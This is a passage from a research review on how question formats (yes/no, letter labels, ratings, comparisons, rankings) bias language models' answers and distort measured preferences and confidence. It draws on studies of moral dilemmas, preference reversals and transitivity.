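A model can word the same decision in several ways, which splits the decision's probability among the wordings. Holtzman and colleagues called this *surface form competition* in 2021, in work that Huang cites. Suppose a model gives "I call the police" a probability of 0.30, "I phone the police" 0.25, "I report him to the police" 0.15 and "I stop him myself" 0.20. Adding up the three police wordings gives calling the police 78% of the two actions' combined probability, with an entropy of 0.76 bits. A program that counts only the exact wordings "I call the police" and "I stop him myself" gives it 60%, with an entropy of 0.97 bits. Having the model answer with a letter largely avoids the problem, because each option then has a single short answer.

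In Huang's data, a strict matching rule rejected 2,400 of 6,912 yes/no answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6 at maximum reasoning effort. All but one of the rejected answers were an ordinary "yes" or "no" with formatting marks and a period. The share of answers that passed ranged from 44% to 78%, depending on the verb in the question and the printed order of the answers. The rule also rejected more answers on the dilemmas where the model was closest to undecided. Dropping the rejected answers could therefore create a difference between formats that doesn't come from the model's decisions.

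### The words yes and no

People tend to agree with survey statements whatever the statements say, which survey researchers call *acquiescence*. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, cites an estimate of about 10% for this effect. Braun tested five language models for the same tendency by asking them questions about legal texts in several forms, such as whether a clause is "Valid" or "Void", whether it is valid, whether they agree that it is valid, and whether they disagree. In English, switching from the two named options to a yes/no question raised the number of answers equivalent to the second option by 31% to 203%. There was no clear pattern in German or Polish.

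Braun concluded that the models were biased toward the word "no", whatever it meant, but the counts for the question with "disagree" do not support this. The table, calculated from Braun's counts, gives the share of English answers equivalent to the first option, such as "Valid".

| Model | Two named options | Yes/no | "Do you agree?" | "Do you disagree?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86% | 59% | 67% | 41% |
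| Mistral-Small-24B | 80% | 38% | 42% | 22% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 88% | 71% | 75% | 47% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 52% | 37% | 38% | 8% |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 37% | 42% | 43% |

A preference for the word "no" should lower the share of first-option answers in the yes/no and "agree" columns, where "no" means the second option, and raise it in the "disagree" column, where "no" means the first. But the share fell in all three. Braun compared the number of "no" answers to the "disagree" question with the original number of second-option answers, even though "no" means the first option there. A consistent model would answer "yes" to exactly one of the "agree" and "disagree" questions, so 50% of its answers would be "yes". Four of the five models answered "yes" 60% to 65% of the time, and GPT-4o did so 49% of the time.

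The models may have been biased against accepting the statement that the clause was valid, or they may have been biased toward the first option when the question named two. Braun's design cannot separate these explanations.

Takayama, Ohagi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Effect of Question Wording Variations on Answer Consistency*, found that many models said "yes" more often when the question invited agreement. Replacing a word with its opposite made the models especially inconsistent. Their analysis suggests that some of these tendencies are already present after the first stage of training, when models learn to continue text, and that later training doesn't fully remove them.

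Some models seem to answer a negated question as if it were not negated. Azizi and colleagues put "Is it false that" in front of yes/no questions, which reverses the right answer. Four open typed decision models gave the same answer as before on 97% to 98% of the questions, and Laya's accuracy fell from 64% to 36%. Qwen2.5-1.5B gave the same answer on 80%. A model that ignores the negation will answer "yes" to both a statement and its opposite, just like a model biased toward the word "yes".

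### How Huang separated the causes

In an ordinary yes/no question, the answer word, its printed position and the verdict coincide. Huang ran an experiment to separate them, using 20 moral dilemmas and ten models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families. The experiment covered 23 configurations of model and reasoning setting, with 1.35 million trials in total. In each dilemma, one action (called the cost–benefit action below) does some harm or breaks a moral rule for a greater good, and the other keeps to the rule.

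The basic unit is a pair of questions that differ in one word, "Do you APPROVE" and "Do you OPPOSE" the cost–benefit action. Let p₊ be the probability that the model favors this action when "yes" stands for it, and p₋ the probability when "no" stands for it. Then

z = p₊ + p₋ − 1 and b = p₊ − p₋.

The first number, z, estimates the model's stance, because a pull toward "yes" or "no" raises one of the two probabilities and lowers the other. The second, b, estimates that pull. A model that firmly supports the action says that it approves of it and does not oppose it, so z is 1 and b is 0. If a model says "no" to everything, p₊ is 0 and p₋ is 1, so z is 0 and b is −1.

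Huang asked each pair with "yes" printed first and again with "no" printed first. A pull toward one of the words has the same effect on b in both orders, while the effect of a pull toward a position changes sign. The average of the two values of b is therefore the word effect, and half their difference is the position effect. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 without thinking, b averaged −0.91 with "yes" first and must have been about −0.49 with "no" first. That gives a word effect of −0.70, toward "no", and a position effect of −0.21, toward the answer printed last.

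This still leaves the word and the verdict together. To separate them, Huang let letters stand for the verdicts, with instructions such as to answer "A" for yes or "B" for no. There were eight forms, which combined the two verbs, the two assignments of letters and the two printed orders. If each affirmative verdict counts as +1 and each negative verdict as −1, four different averages of the eight answers isolate four effects:

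| Effect | Reverse the sign of the answer when | A model scores 1 if it always |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict attachment | never | gives the affirmative verdict |
| Stance | the question says "oppose" | favors the cost–benefit action |
| Label pull | B means yes | answers A |
| Position pull | yes is printed second | gives the verdict printed first |

A model that always answers A scores 1 for label pull and 0 for the other three, because A means yes in half of the forms for each verb and each order. The same holds for the other behaviors.

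### Two models with different biases

Claude Sonnet 4.5 without thinking had the largest total in the experiment, −0.91. This means that when "yes" was printed first, it answered "no" at least 91% of the time on average, both when asked if it approved and when asked if it opposed. Almost all of the total came from the word and the position, since the verdict attachment was only +0.04, with an interval that included zero. The exact size is uncertain because of missing answers. Only 43% of the planned sets of four yes/no forms were complete for this configuration, and its letter results cover 11 dilemmas.

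GPT-5.6-Luna with no reasoning effort had a total of only −0.08, with an interval that included zero, so an ordinary test with reversed questions would have shown almost no bias. But in the letter forms, its verdict attachment was +0.42, the largest in the experiment. It gave the affirmative verdict about 71% of the time, when a consistent model would give it half the time. The effect also appeared when Huang replaced the letters with other labels, such as 1 and 2 or plus and minus signs. Luna's stance in the yes/no questions still had a correlation of 0.92 with its ratings of the same dilemmas, so it was not simply failing to distinguish "approve" from "oppose".

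It is less clear why the attachment doesn't appear in Luna's yes/no answers. The word effect in those answers combines any bias for or against the word itself with any attachment to the verdict, and for Luna it was only −0.03. Either a bias against the word "yes" cancels the attachment, or the attachment arises only when the model has to translate a verdict into a label.

Verdict attachment also depends on how the question is reversed. In a follow-up, Huang replaced the approve/oppose pairs with separate questions about the two opposite actions. Luna's verdict attachment fell from +0.42 to +0.13, with an interval that included zero. Its word effect grew from −0.03 to −0.29, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's grew from −0.70 to −0.85. The +0.42 therefore applies to questions that swap "approve" and "oppose", and may not apply to yes/no questions in general.

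All 23 configurations had at least one effect whose interval excluded zero, and 20 still did after Huang corrected for the number of tests and set a minimum effect size. In the yes/no forms, both Gemini models leaned toward the answer printed first, while every Claude model with a sizable position effect leaned toward the last. No single correction would therefore suit all the models.

The main analysis covers 18 dilemmas, because some models refused to answer the two about a veterinarian. The average for each dilemma is precise because there were a million trials, but the results could still change with other dilemmas by an unknown amount. Huang estimated that the 95% intervals covered the true value about 90% of the time on average. All the dilemmas are moral, and the models may have seen them in training, so the effect sizes may differ for factual questions or grading.

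### One stance, two entropies

Huang also fitted a model that predicts how a format effect depends on the dilemma:

p₊ = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ + m)/s)) and p₋ = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − m)/s)).

Here θ is the model's stance on the dilemma, from −1 to 1, taken from separate ratings of the two actions. The *susceptibility* m is how far the format shifts the stance. The *transition width* s is how gradually the probability moves from 0 to 1 as the stance changes, so a decisive model has a small s.

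Suppose θ = 0.2, m = 0.3 and s = 0.2. In the first form, (0.2 + 0.3)/0.2 = 2.5, which gives a probability of 0.92 and an entropy of 0.39 bits. In the second, (0.2 − 0.3)/0.2 = −0.5, which gives a probability of 0.38 and an entropy of 0.96 bits. Without any format effect, the same stance would give a probability of 0.73 and an entropy of 0.84 bits. The model therefore looks fairly sure of the action in the first form, but undecided and leaning slightly against it in the second.

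A decisive model can hide its susceptibility. In the table, m is 0.3 in every row.

| Stance θ | Width s | p₊ | p₋ | b | Entropies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.92 | 0.38 | 0.55 | 0.39 and 0.96 bits |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.17 | 0.09 and 0.69 bits |
| 0.6 | 0.03 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0 and 0 bits |
| 0.2 | 0.03 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.97 | 0 and 0.22 bits |

With a stance of 0.6 and a width of 0.03, the format has no visible effect because both probabilities are already almost 1. If the stance drops to 0.2, the same model almost completely reverses its decision between formats, with low entropy in both. In this formula, the decision reverses whenever m is larger than θ, however decisive the model is. A test with only easy dilemmas would therefore miss a decisive model's susceptibility to the format.

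A small average effect is better evidence of a small word effect when the model is close to undecided. GPT-5.4-mini without reasoning was close to undecided on 17 of the 18 dilemmas, so a word effect should have been easy to see. Its fitted m was −0.03, with an interval from −0.12 to 0.09, which is good evidence against a large effect but doesn't rule out a moderate one. Gemini 3 Flash was close to undecided on only three dilemmas. Its average effects were near zero, but according to the fit, strong preferences hid a pull toward "no" and a pull toward the first answer. Claude Opus 5 at maximum reasoning effort had an s of 0.03, and its answers were too decisive to estimate m precisely from these dilemmas.

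The transition width s differs from the sampling temperature, since s ranged from 0.03 to 0.95 even though every trial ran at a temperature of 1. In two open models whose token probabilities Huang could read, reasoning roughly halved s at the same temperature.

To test the formula, Huang fitted it to Claude Haiku 4.5 with thinking turned off and predicted the average effects on ten new dilemmas before looking at the yes/no answers. The predicted word effect was −0.44 and the observed effect was −0.49. For position, the values were −0.37 and −0.32. The predictions for single dilemmas were poor, with correlations of 0.20 for word and 0.39 for position, and reusing the old average would have predicted the position effect better. The formula is useful for describing why format effects are largest near a tie, but it doesn't reliably predict how the format will change a particular answer.

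### What reasoning changes

Reasoning reduced the largest word and position effects. Huang found that it moved the total for Claude Sonnet 4.5 toward zero by 0.70, and the totals for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 5 by about 0.3. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, maximum reasoning effort shrank the position effect from −0.13 to −0.02 but did not clearly change the word effect.

Raising GPT-5.6-Luna's reasoning effort from none to low to high reduced its verdict attachment from +0.42 to +0.32 to +0.22. This improvement doesn't show in the total, which stayed almost unchanged at −0.08, −0.07 and −0.09.

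The reasoning setting can also be misleading, because models often don't use the reasoning they are allowed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced no reasoning in 96.5% of calls at low effort, and it typically used seven tokens when given a budget of 8,000. Comparing these settings therefore gives only weak evidence about the effect of reasoning, and studies should report how many reasoning tokens the model produced.

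### Ratings and free text

Format also affects ratings, but much less than it affects yes/no answers. Huang's ratings measure stance without a yes/no answer. They came from 24 conditions that varied the scale, its direction, and the wording of the question (whether an action was acceptable, right or something one should do). The typical spread of the stance between equivalent forms was 0.10 to 0.21 on a scale from −1 to 1, while the yes/no effects reached 0.91.

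For the typical configuration, random variation between repeated ratings explained only about 10% of the differences between forms. Across the panel, 40% of repeated ratings were identical. Repeating the same rating question more often would therefore do little to remove the format effect. The choice between "acceptable", "right" and "should" accounted for 45% of the variation between forms, while the choice between a 0–10 and a 0–100 scale accounted for only 2% to 3%.

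In the free-text check, the models stated their decisions in their own words, and both transcribing models found a clear decision in 97.5% of 23,035 statements from 21 configurations. The transcribing models disagreed on 159 statements, always about whether the statement contained a decision and never about which action it chose. For the typical configuration, the stance from free text had a correlation of 0.87 with both the stance from ratings and z from the yes/no questions.

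This is good evidence that the model has a stable preference despite its conflicting yes/no answers. It doesn't show which format has the right entropy, because the correlation compares how the model's stance varies from one dilemma to the next. It would be just as high if the free-text decisions were all much firmer than the ratings.

### Option names that override their definitions

*Type-Safe Is Not Error-Free* (Sun, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tests whether typed decision models follow an option's name or its written definition. It swaps the definitions and leaves the names in place. In one task, "yes" normally means a human should inspect a computer run, and "no" means no human attention is needed. After the swap, "yes" means no attention is needed, so a model that follows the definitions should switch its answer.

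On 1,200 questions, the swap made Laya choose the other definition 76.9% of the time when the names were "yes" and "no", but only 6.5% of the time when they were 0 and 1. For Jev, the figures were 32.5% and 2.1%. Random strings such as "xg6a6" worked about as well as numbers, so the problem seems to come from the meaning of the names.

Defining "yes" as "no attention is needed" might confuse anyone, so Azizi and colleagues also ran a test in which the option names didn't contradict their definitions. The definitions gave the rule for escalating a support ticket. They named the options either "escalate" and "hold", with matching definitions, or A and B. Laya was right on 74% of tickets with the meaningful names and 89% with the letters.

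The researchers traced the effect of the option names to how the software writes the request. Laya receives each option's name followed by its definition. VON, another open model, receives only the definition, so its probabilities stayed exactly the same whatever the names were. The researchers then changed the inputs without retraining either model. When they removed the names from Laya's input, the effect disappeared. When they added names to VON's input, its accuracy on ordinary classification tasks with misleading names fell from 85% to 23%.

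Ordinary language models can show the effect too. On the ticket task, replacing the meaningful names with letters raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy by 12 points and Mistral-7B's by 15. But meaningful names help when they describe the answer well. On ordinary classification tasks, removing them lowered Laya's accuracy from 85% to 81%.

Misleading names lowered Laya's accuracy on those tasks from 85% to 14%, but its average confidence fell only from 0.40 to 0.34, so the problem is hard to detect from the reported uncertainty.

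### Formats that were rare in training

A model may also be less certain in a format that was rare in its training data. This hypothesis could explain why the Compare template had higher entropy in the 2023 moral survey.

The closest evidence comes from Sun and colleagues. Swapping definitions changed 63% of Laya's decisions for two pairs of names that it had learned to return in training ("yes" and "no", "true" and "false"), and 47% for three pairs that it had not, such as "accepted" and "rejected". Familiar names may influence Laya more, but the first two pairs may also have stronger meanings, since they also affected Jev and another model, Open-Jev, the most. Sun and colleagues also measured how strongly names influence a decision, not whether a rare format raises the entropy.

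Researchers could test this directly by training copies of one model on different proportions of compare questions and then measuring the entropy of their answers in each format.

### People are sensitive to wording too

Li, Papay and Klinger (2025), in *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?*, gave people and five open language models the same reworded instructions for rating how offensive a text is and for naming the emotion in it. For each instruction and text, they collected answers from ten people and 100 answers from each model, then measured how much each rewording changed the distribution of answers.

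The average Jensen–Shannon divergence from the original wording was 0.32 for people and 0.22 for the models. The gap doesn't show that people are more sensitive, because two samples of only ten answers differ a good deal by chance. For people, adding "or" to the list of labels in the offensiveness task gave a divergence of 0.31, and reversing the list gave 0.32. For the models, adding "or" gave 0.03 to 0.10, and reversing the list gave 0.18 to 0.48. So the models reacted much more to the reversal than to the trivial addition of "or", while people reacted about equally to both.

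However, replacing the labels with different ones also changed people's answers significantly in both tasks. So did reversing the list in the offensiveness task and misspelling labels in the emotion task. Large effects from new labels therefore don't indicate a fault specific to language models, since different labels can change the meaning of a question.

Models seem to differ from people more on yes/no questions about moral dilemmas. Most of Huang's dilemmas come from a 2025 study by Cheung, Maier and Lieder, who found that models gave the same answer to opposite questions far more often than people's sensitivity to wording would predict.

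## Do direct, compare and rank questions reveal the same preferences?

A model that prefers calling the police to stopping the boy should show that preference whether it chooses an action, compares the two or ranks all three actions. This follows from *procedure invariance*, the principle that equivalent ways of asking for a preference, such as asking for a choice or for two ratings, should give the same order. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2018) distinguishes it from *description invariance*, which requires the preference to stay the same when the same options are described differently, for example when option A is renamed.

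Procedure invariance requires a model to rank the options the same way in each question format, but not to be equally sure of its choice. A model that chooses to call the police 60% of the time in one format and 95% in another satisfies it, even though the two entropies differ.

The principle applies only if the questions are equivalent. *Mind the Gap* describes a protocol that ranks 16 values twice, once from abstract questions about which of two values is more important and once from a model's choices in 3,000 concrete dilemmas. The dilemmas include circumstances that the abstract questions lack, so a model could reasonably give two different rankings.

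### Preference reversals in people

People violate procedure invariance in a well-documented way, which Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic described in 1971. Suppose a safe bet has a 90% chance of paying $10, and a long shot has a 25% chance of paying $36. Both are worth $9 on average. Many people choose the safe bet but set a higher selling price for the long shot when they price each bet separately. They could not do both if each bet had one fixed value to them.

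Some reversals would occur by chance because people are not perfectly consistent. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026) describes the usual check, which compares the share of people who choose the safe bet but price the long shot higher with the share who choose the long shot but price the safe bet higher. The two kinds of reversal would be equally common if choices and prices favored the safe bet with the same probability and varied independently.

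Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman concluded in 1990 that the main cause of preference reversals was a failure of procedure invariance. According to *Preference reversal in quantum decision theory* (2015), they found that people give the payoff more weight when they set a price than when they choose. A common explanation is that a price and a payoff are both amounts of money, so a pricing question draws attention to the payoff.

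The effect also appears outside gambles. In *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (2024), people mostly chose earlier payments over later ones, but on average valued the later ones more highly when they priced each separately. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* describes an older experiment about two programs for cleaning up a polluted beach. Of the 104 people who chose directly, 48% preferred the first program. Another 170 people filled in a missing figure to make the two programs equally good, and only 12% of their answers implied a preference for the first.

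### The same test on language models

A preregistered experiment tested Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4-Pro, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-5.5 on gambles of this kind. It used 28 pairs of bets, each with a safe bet and a long shot, three versions of the prompt, and each model's lowest and highest reasoning settings. In separate conversations, the model chose between the two bets, set a selling price for the safe bet, or set a selling price for the long shot. Each question was asked ten times.

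Let c be the share of choices that favor the safe bet. Let v be the probability that a randomly drawn price for the safe bet exceeds one for the long shot, counting ties as half, as in the earlier conversion of ratings. The inconsistency rate is then

c(1 − v) + (1 − c)v.

The first term covers choosing the safe bet and pricing the long shot higher, and the second covers the opposite. A high rate doesn't by itself show a reversal. If c and v are both 0.5, the formats agree exactly, but the rate is 50% because independent coin flips disagree half the time. The results therefore also include |c − v|, the smallest disagreement compatible with the two probabilities, which is zero in this case.

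| Prompt with probabilities as decimals | Lowest reasoning | Highest reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Inconsistency rate | 48.4% | 30.7% |
| Chooses safe bet, prices long shot higher | 38.9% | 25.4% |
| Chooses long shot, prices safe bet higher | 9.5% | 5.3% |
| Smallest possible disagreement | 34.2% | 27.1% |

One kind of reversal is much more common than the other, so independent noise around a shared probability can't explain them. The difference between the two terms in the formula equals c − v. On average, the safe bet was favored more often in choices than in prices, by 29 percentage points at the lowest setting and 20 points at the highest.

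Reasoning reduced the inconsistency rate by 17.7 points, but the smallest possible disagreement fell by 7.1 points. More than half of the improvement therefore came from the answers becoming less random, and the rest came from the two formats moving closer together. All four models improved, Claude the most and GPT the least.

The experiment also included eight pairs in which one gamble was plainly better than the other, and the inconsistency rate for these was low. The models could evidently choose and price gambles sensibly, and the inconsistency arose when probability and payoff favored different gambles.

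The human studies found reversals within one person's answers, while this experiment compared answers from separate conversations, so it can't show whether a model would contradict itself within one conversation. The models' training data probably also included descriptions of the original experiments, so the models may be reproducing a known human pattern. But a company that asks a model in one call which sales lead to pursue, and in another what each lead is worth, is also using answers from separate conversations.

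### Comparing questions by confidence

The formats can also give different measures of how sure a model is. *Language Models Prefer What They Know* (Shrivastava, Kumar and Liang, 2025) tested whether models judge their own confidence better by comparison than when asked directly. When asked directly, models tend to repeat a few numbers. In earlier work cited in the paper, GPT-4 stated a confidence of 0.9 for half of all questions across 12 datasets, so a user can't use the score to tell which of those answers are more reliable.

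Their method first has the model answer all the questions. It then shows the model two questions with its answers and asks which one it is more confident it answered correctly. The method pairs each question with several others chosen at random. A rating system then turns the model's choices into a score for each question, much as chess ratings are calculated from game results. They tried Elo, TrueSkill and Bradley–Terry as the rating system.

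Shrivastava and colleagues tested five models on 250 questions from each of 14 multiple-choice tasks. Their main measure was the area under the *selective accuracy* curve, which is the average of a model's accuracy on its most confident 10% of answers, its most confident 20%, and so on up to all of them. Random confidence scores would give a value equal to the model's overall accuracy, and better scores give a higher value. The table shows the gain from comparisons, in percentage points, over a single stated confidence and over a method that combines 15 sampled answers and their stated confidences.

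| Model | Gain over one stated confidence | Gain over sampled confidences |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6.1 | 4.9 |
| GPT-4 | 4.1 | 1.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3.2 | 0.8 |
| GPT-4o | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.1 | −0.1 |

The average gains were 3.5 and 1.7 points. Using the best of the three rating methods for each model slightly inflates these gains, although the three performed similarly. The sampling method can also change the model's answer, so the second column may partly reflect accuracy rather than the quality of the confidence scores.

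The gains varied by subject. For Llama, comparisons raised the value in college chemistry from 0.585 to 0.751, but the sampling method did better on commonsense questions, with 0.920 against 0.870 for comparisons on one set. Asking GPT-4o to reason before each comparison lowered its average from 87.2% to 86.8%. Sometimes the model invented evidence while reasoning, which left it confident in both answers.

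When GPT-4o judged which of two questions was harder for it without seeing its answers, its average fell to 81.9%. A single confidence stated with the answer reached 84.0%. Much of what the comparisons measure therefore seems to be question difficulty.

Shrivastava and colleagues rescaled the resulting scores so that the lowest in a set becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. The scores are therefore not probabilities, since a model that answered every question correctly would still have a confidence of 0 on one of them. A person can use the scores to decide which answers to check first, but a single question has no score until the model has compared it with others.

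### Where ratings do as well as comparisons

Results from other tasks are less favorable to comparisons. *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* tested five open models on three properties of political texts: fear of immigration in survey answers, negativity in campaign advertisements, and grandstanding in congressional hearings. The models either rated each text from 1 to 9 or picked the more extreme of two texts, with each pair shown in both orders. The reference scores came from people's comparisons of the same texts.

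Comparisons did better than ratings when the researchers used only the number the model wrote. Those numbers clustered on a few values; Llama 3.3 70B, for example, gave most of the advertisements a 1 or an 8. When the researchers instead averaged all the numbers from 1 to 9, weighted by their token probabilities, the ratings matched or beat the comparisons. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-72B with five worked examples in the prompt. The correlation measures agreement on the order of the texts, and the error measures the distance from the reference scores on a scale from 0 to 1.

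| Property | Correlation: comparisons | Correlation: ratings | Error: comparisons | Error: ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of immigration | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| Negativity | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| Grandstanding | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.19 | 0.29 |

Ratings gave a better order than comparisons in all three tasks, though the difference for immigration is within the margin of error. Comparisons came closer to the reference scores in two of the three. The ratings did well even though the reference was built from comparisons, which if anything should have favored the compare format. Earlier research found the opposite pattern in people, whose comparisons were more reliable than their ratings.

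The weighted average works only if the model spreads its probability over several numbers. Llama 3.3 70B put nearly all its probability on one number for each rating, so averaging hardly changed the result, and its scores still bunched together. The method also needs token probabilities.

*Likert or Not* (Godfrey, Nie and colleagues, 2025) compared ratings with rankings for sorting search results. Four models either rated the relevance of each document to a query separately or put a list of documents in order. The lists were too long for one prompt, so the ranking methods sorted them in overlapping or separate batches. Godfrey and colleagues scored the results with NDCG@10, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the most relevant documents are near the top of the first ten.

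The number of points on the rating scale made a large difference. Over the ten public datasets, GPT-4o averaged 0.527 with a two-point scale, 0.571 with an 11-point scale and 0.585 with ranking. The longer scale closed about three quarters of the gap between two-point rating and ranking. Many earlier studies had compared rankings with yes/no relevance judgments, which made direct questions look worse than they are.

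Ranking was significantly better than 11-point ratings in nine of the 40 combinations of model and public dataset. The formats may still differ in the other 31, because a small difference can go undetected. On two private collections of tax and accounting documents, whose relevance labels the models can't have seen in training, ranking was significantly better for every model, though usually only slightly. Godfrey and colleagues leave open which properties of a search task make ranking worthwhile.

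They also asked the models to rank a list and rate each document in the same answer, to see whether comparing documents improved the ratings. They measured how well the ratings separated relevant from irrelevant documents, giving extra weight to mistakes near the top. Ranking improved the ratings in 10 of the 40 combinations, while both ranking methods made them significantly worse in 17.

These results are consistent if comparisons help mainly where direct answers are too coarse. Stated confidence bunches around 0.9 because a model has few reference points for choosing the number, and a second question provides one. Ratings of political texts also bunch, but the token probabilities can recover distinctions that the written number hides. Relevance has a written rubric, and 11 levels are usually enough. The purpose also matters, since search requires only the order of the documents, while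 research on how much two speeches differ also requires the distance between them.

### Comparisons that contradict the model's own numbers

For some questions, the direct format is clearly better. In *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked ten open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters questions such as which of two rivers is longer, and also asked for each river's length. The questions covered ten attributes, including building height and city population.

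For every model, comparing its numerical estimates for two items gave the right answer more often than asking it to compare the items. A model could give lengths that put two rivers in the right order and then name the wrong river as the longer. The test slightly favors the numerical estimates, because the researchers used the most confident of three estimates but averaged the comparisons over 12 prompts. Still, the smallest models were barely better than chance at comparing, even though their own estimates would have given better answers.

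Lehmann and colleagues then looked for the shortcuts the models used to compare entities. They built a balanced set of questions in which each cue pointed to the right answer half the time, independently of the others. The order of the two names had the strongest effect. The models also tended to choose the more famous entity, and their accuracy was 1.1 to 1.25 times as high when that entity was the larger one. Whether a name tends to appear near words such as "longest" had a weaker effect.

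For the smallest models, a simple statistical formula based on these cues predicted the comparisons better than the models' own numbers did. The larger models relied more on their numbers, especially where the numbers were accurate, which explains why they made more accurate comparisons than some smaller models with more accurate numbers. When models of any size wrote out their reasoning, their comparisons agreed more with their numbers.

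The contrast with the confidence experiment probably comes from what the models learned in training. Training texts often include the length of a river but rarely compare two arbitrary rivers, so the direct question is closer to the stored fact. Few include how likely a particular model is to answer a particular question correctly.

### What transitivity can and cannot show

Researchers can check whether a model's comparisons are consistent even when there is no correct answer. Comparisons are *transitive* if a model that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Since the answers vary between runs, researchers use probabilistic versions of this rule. Under the *weak* version, if A beats B and B beats C at least half the time each, then A must also beat C at least half the time.

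*Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober, 2025) applied this test to ten Llama 2 and Llama 3 models, some base and some fine-tuned for chat or instructions. The study used five sets of gambles from experiments on people and six ways of writing the probabilities and prizes, for 60,000 choices in total. It found substantial evidence of intransitive choices in only 11 cases, all in fine-tuned models.

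A model can pass this test without having a preference. The researchers combined the answers from both orders of each pair, so a model that always picks the first gamble is counted as choosing each gamble in a pair with probability 0.5, which satisfies weak transitivity. A model that always picks the more famous of two cities is also transitive, because fame puts the cities in a single order.

Circles can also arise by chance, so *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of models' film preferences, compares the number of circles with two baselines. The first is fair coin flips, which form a circle in 25% of triads. The second is choices simulated from the strengths fitted to each model.

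Circles can even come from a model whose every ranking is consistent. Suppose a model follows each of these orders a third of the time:

- police > stop > parents
- stop > parents > police
- parents > police > stop

The police option ranks above stopping the boy in two of the three orders, stopping him ranks above telling his parents in two, and telling his parents ranks above the police option in two. Compare questions would therefore show a cycle, with a probability of 2/3 for the preferred option in each pair and an entropy of 0.92 bits, even though a rank question would show three coherent orders. Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober also tested this kind of mixture, as a second definition of transitivity.

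### Why decisive comparisons do not show coherent preferences

A model can answer every comparison with complete certainty and still have no overall order of preference. For example, if it settles each pair once by a coin flip and then always gives the same answer, each comparison has zero entropy, but on average a quarter of all triads are circular.

This distinction is central to the debate about *Utility Engineering*, in which Mazeika and colleagues argued that language models have coherent values. Larger models were more decisive in the choices used to fit the utilities. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that decisive preferences could be either coherent or randomly arranged, so they also tested whether the preferences were transitive and how well the fitted utilities predicted the choices. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of triads were circular (A preferred to B, B to C, and C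 to A), compared with 25% in the coin-flip model. The predictions also improved with model size.

These results are good evidence of a consistent order within the compare format. Mazeika and colleagues report one test of whether the same order appears in another format. They asked open questions, such as which painting from a museum the model would save from a fire, and checked whether the answer was the option with the highest fitted utility. The largest models gave that option in over 60% of cases. This is well above chance if there are many options, but in a substantial share of cases the direct answer differed from the favorite in the comparisons.

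In their most discussed result, Mazeika and colleagues calculated from GPT-4o's comparisons that it would trade about ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. They note that the model may deny any such preference if asked directly. They treat the comparisons as revealing a hidden value, but a failure of procedure invariance could also explain the conflict between the two formats.

*Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) challenged this result by adding an answer for indifference, after which the preferences between countries failed to replicate. Suppose a model picks one country 90% of the time when it must choose, but says it is indifferent 95% of the time when that answer is allowed. Its answers have low entropy in both formats, yet they suggest opposite conclusions about its values. The model may still have a preference, since it may have learned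 to give neutral answers on sensitive subjects. Its tendency to pick one country could also matter in a product that forces a choice.

In a separate test, Khan and colleagues asked five models 180 opinion survey questions. They varied the format by reversing the answer scale or asking for the text of an answer instead of its number. These changes often moved the average response by more than the standard deviation between countries in the human data, which is 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. Researchers who used only one format could easily mistake its effect for a cultural leaning.

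Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, questioned whether a single order underlies the comparisons. They had seven open models compare 50 jokes, 50 characters in self-driving car dilemmas, 50 city populations and 50 atomic half-lives. They tested for strong transitivity, which is stricter than weak transitivity. If a model prefers calling the police to stopping the boy 70% of the time, and stopping the boy to telling his parents 80% of the time, strong transitivity requires it to prefer calling the police to telling his parents at least 80% of the time.

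In nearly all cases, the models broke this rule more than sampling noise would explain, and the violations remained significant within a single prompt wording and order. Chawla and colleagues conclude that no single preference order with the same kind of random noise on every option can produce these answers.

This is consistent with the model that Mazeika and colleagues fitted, because the model allows each option its own amount of noise. Suppose the utilities of calling the police, stopping the boy and telling his parents average 2, 1 and 0, with standard deviations of 5, 0.5 and 0.5. Stopping the boy then beats telling his parents 92% of the time, but calling the police beats telling his parents only 65% of the time. Strong transitivity fails even though the average utilities have a fixed order. Circular preferences are harder to reconcile with a single order. In one example, GPT-OSS 20B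 would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

Chawla and colleagues propose that a model draws on several internally consistent orders, as in the three-order example above. They suggest that training on text and feedback from many people gives a model many perspectives. Their mixture model often predicted unseen choices better than a single order did. In the car dilemmas, the estimated number of orders ranged from 1.0 for Gemma 4 31B to 4.9 for DeepSeek-R1 14B.

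That explanation fits jokes and moral dilemmas better than facts. Fitting OLMo 3 7B's answers about city populations took about 4.9 orders, even though only one order is correct. Some of the fitted orders may therefore reflect shortcuts, such as judging cities by fame, rather than different values. Estimates near five are also less reliable, because the method recovered up to four orders reliably in simulated data but did worse with five.

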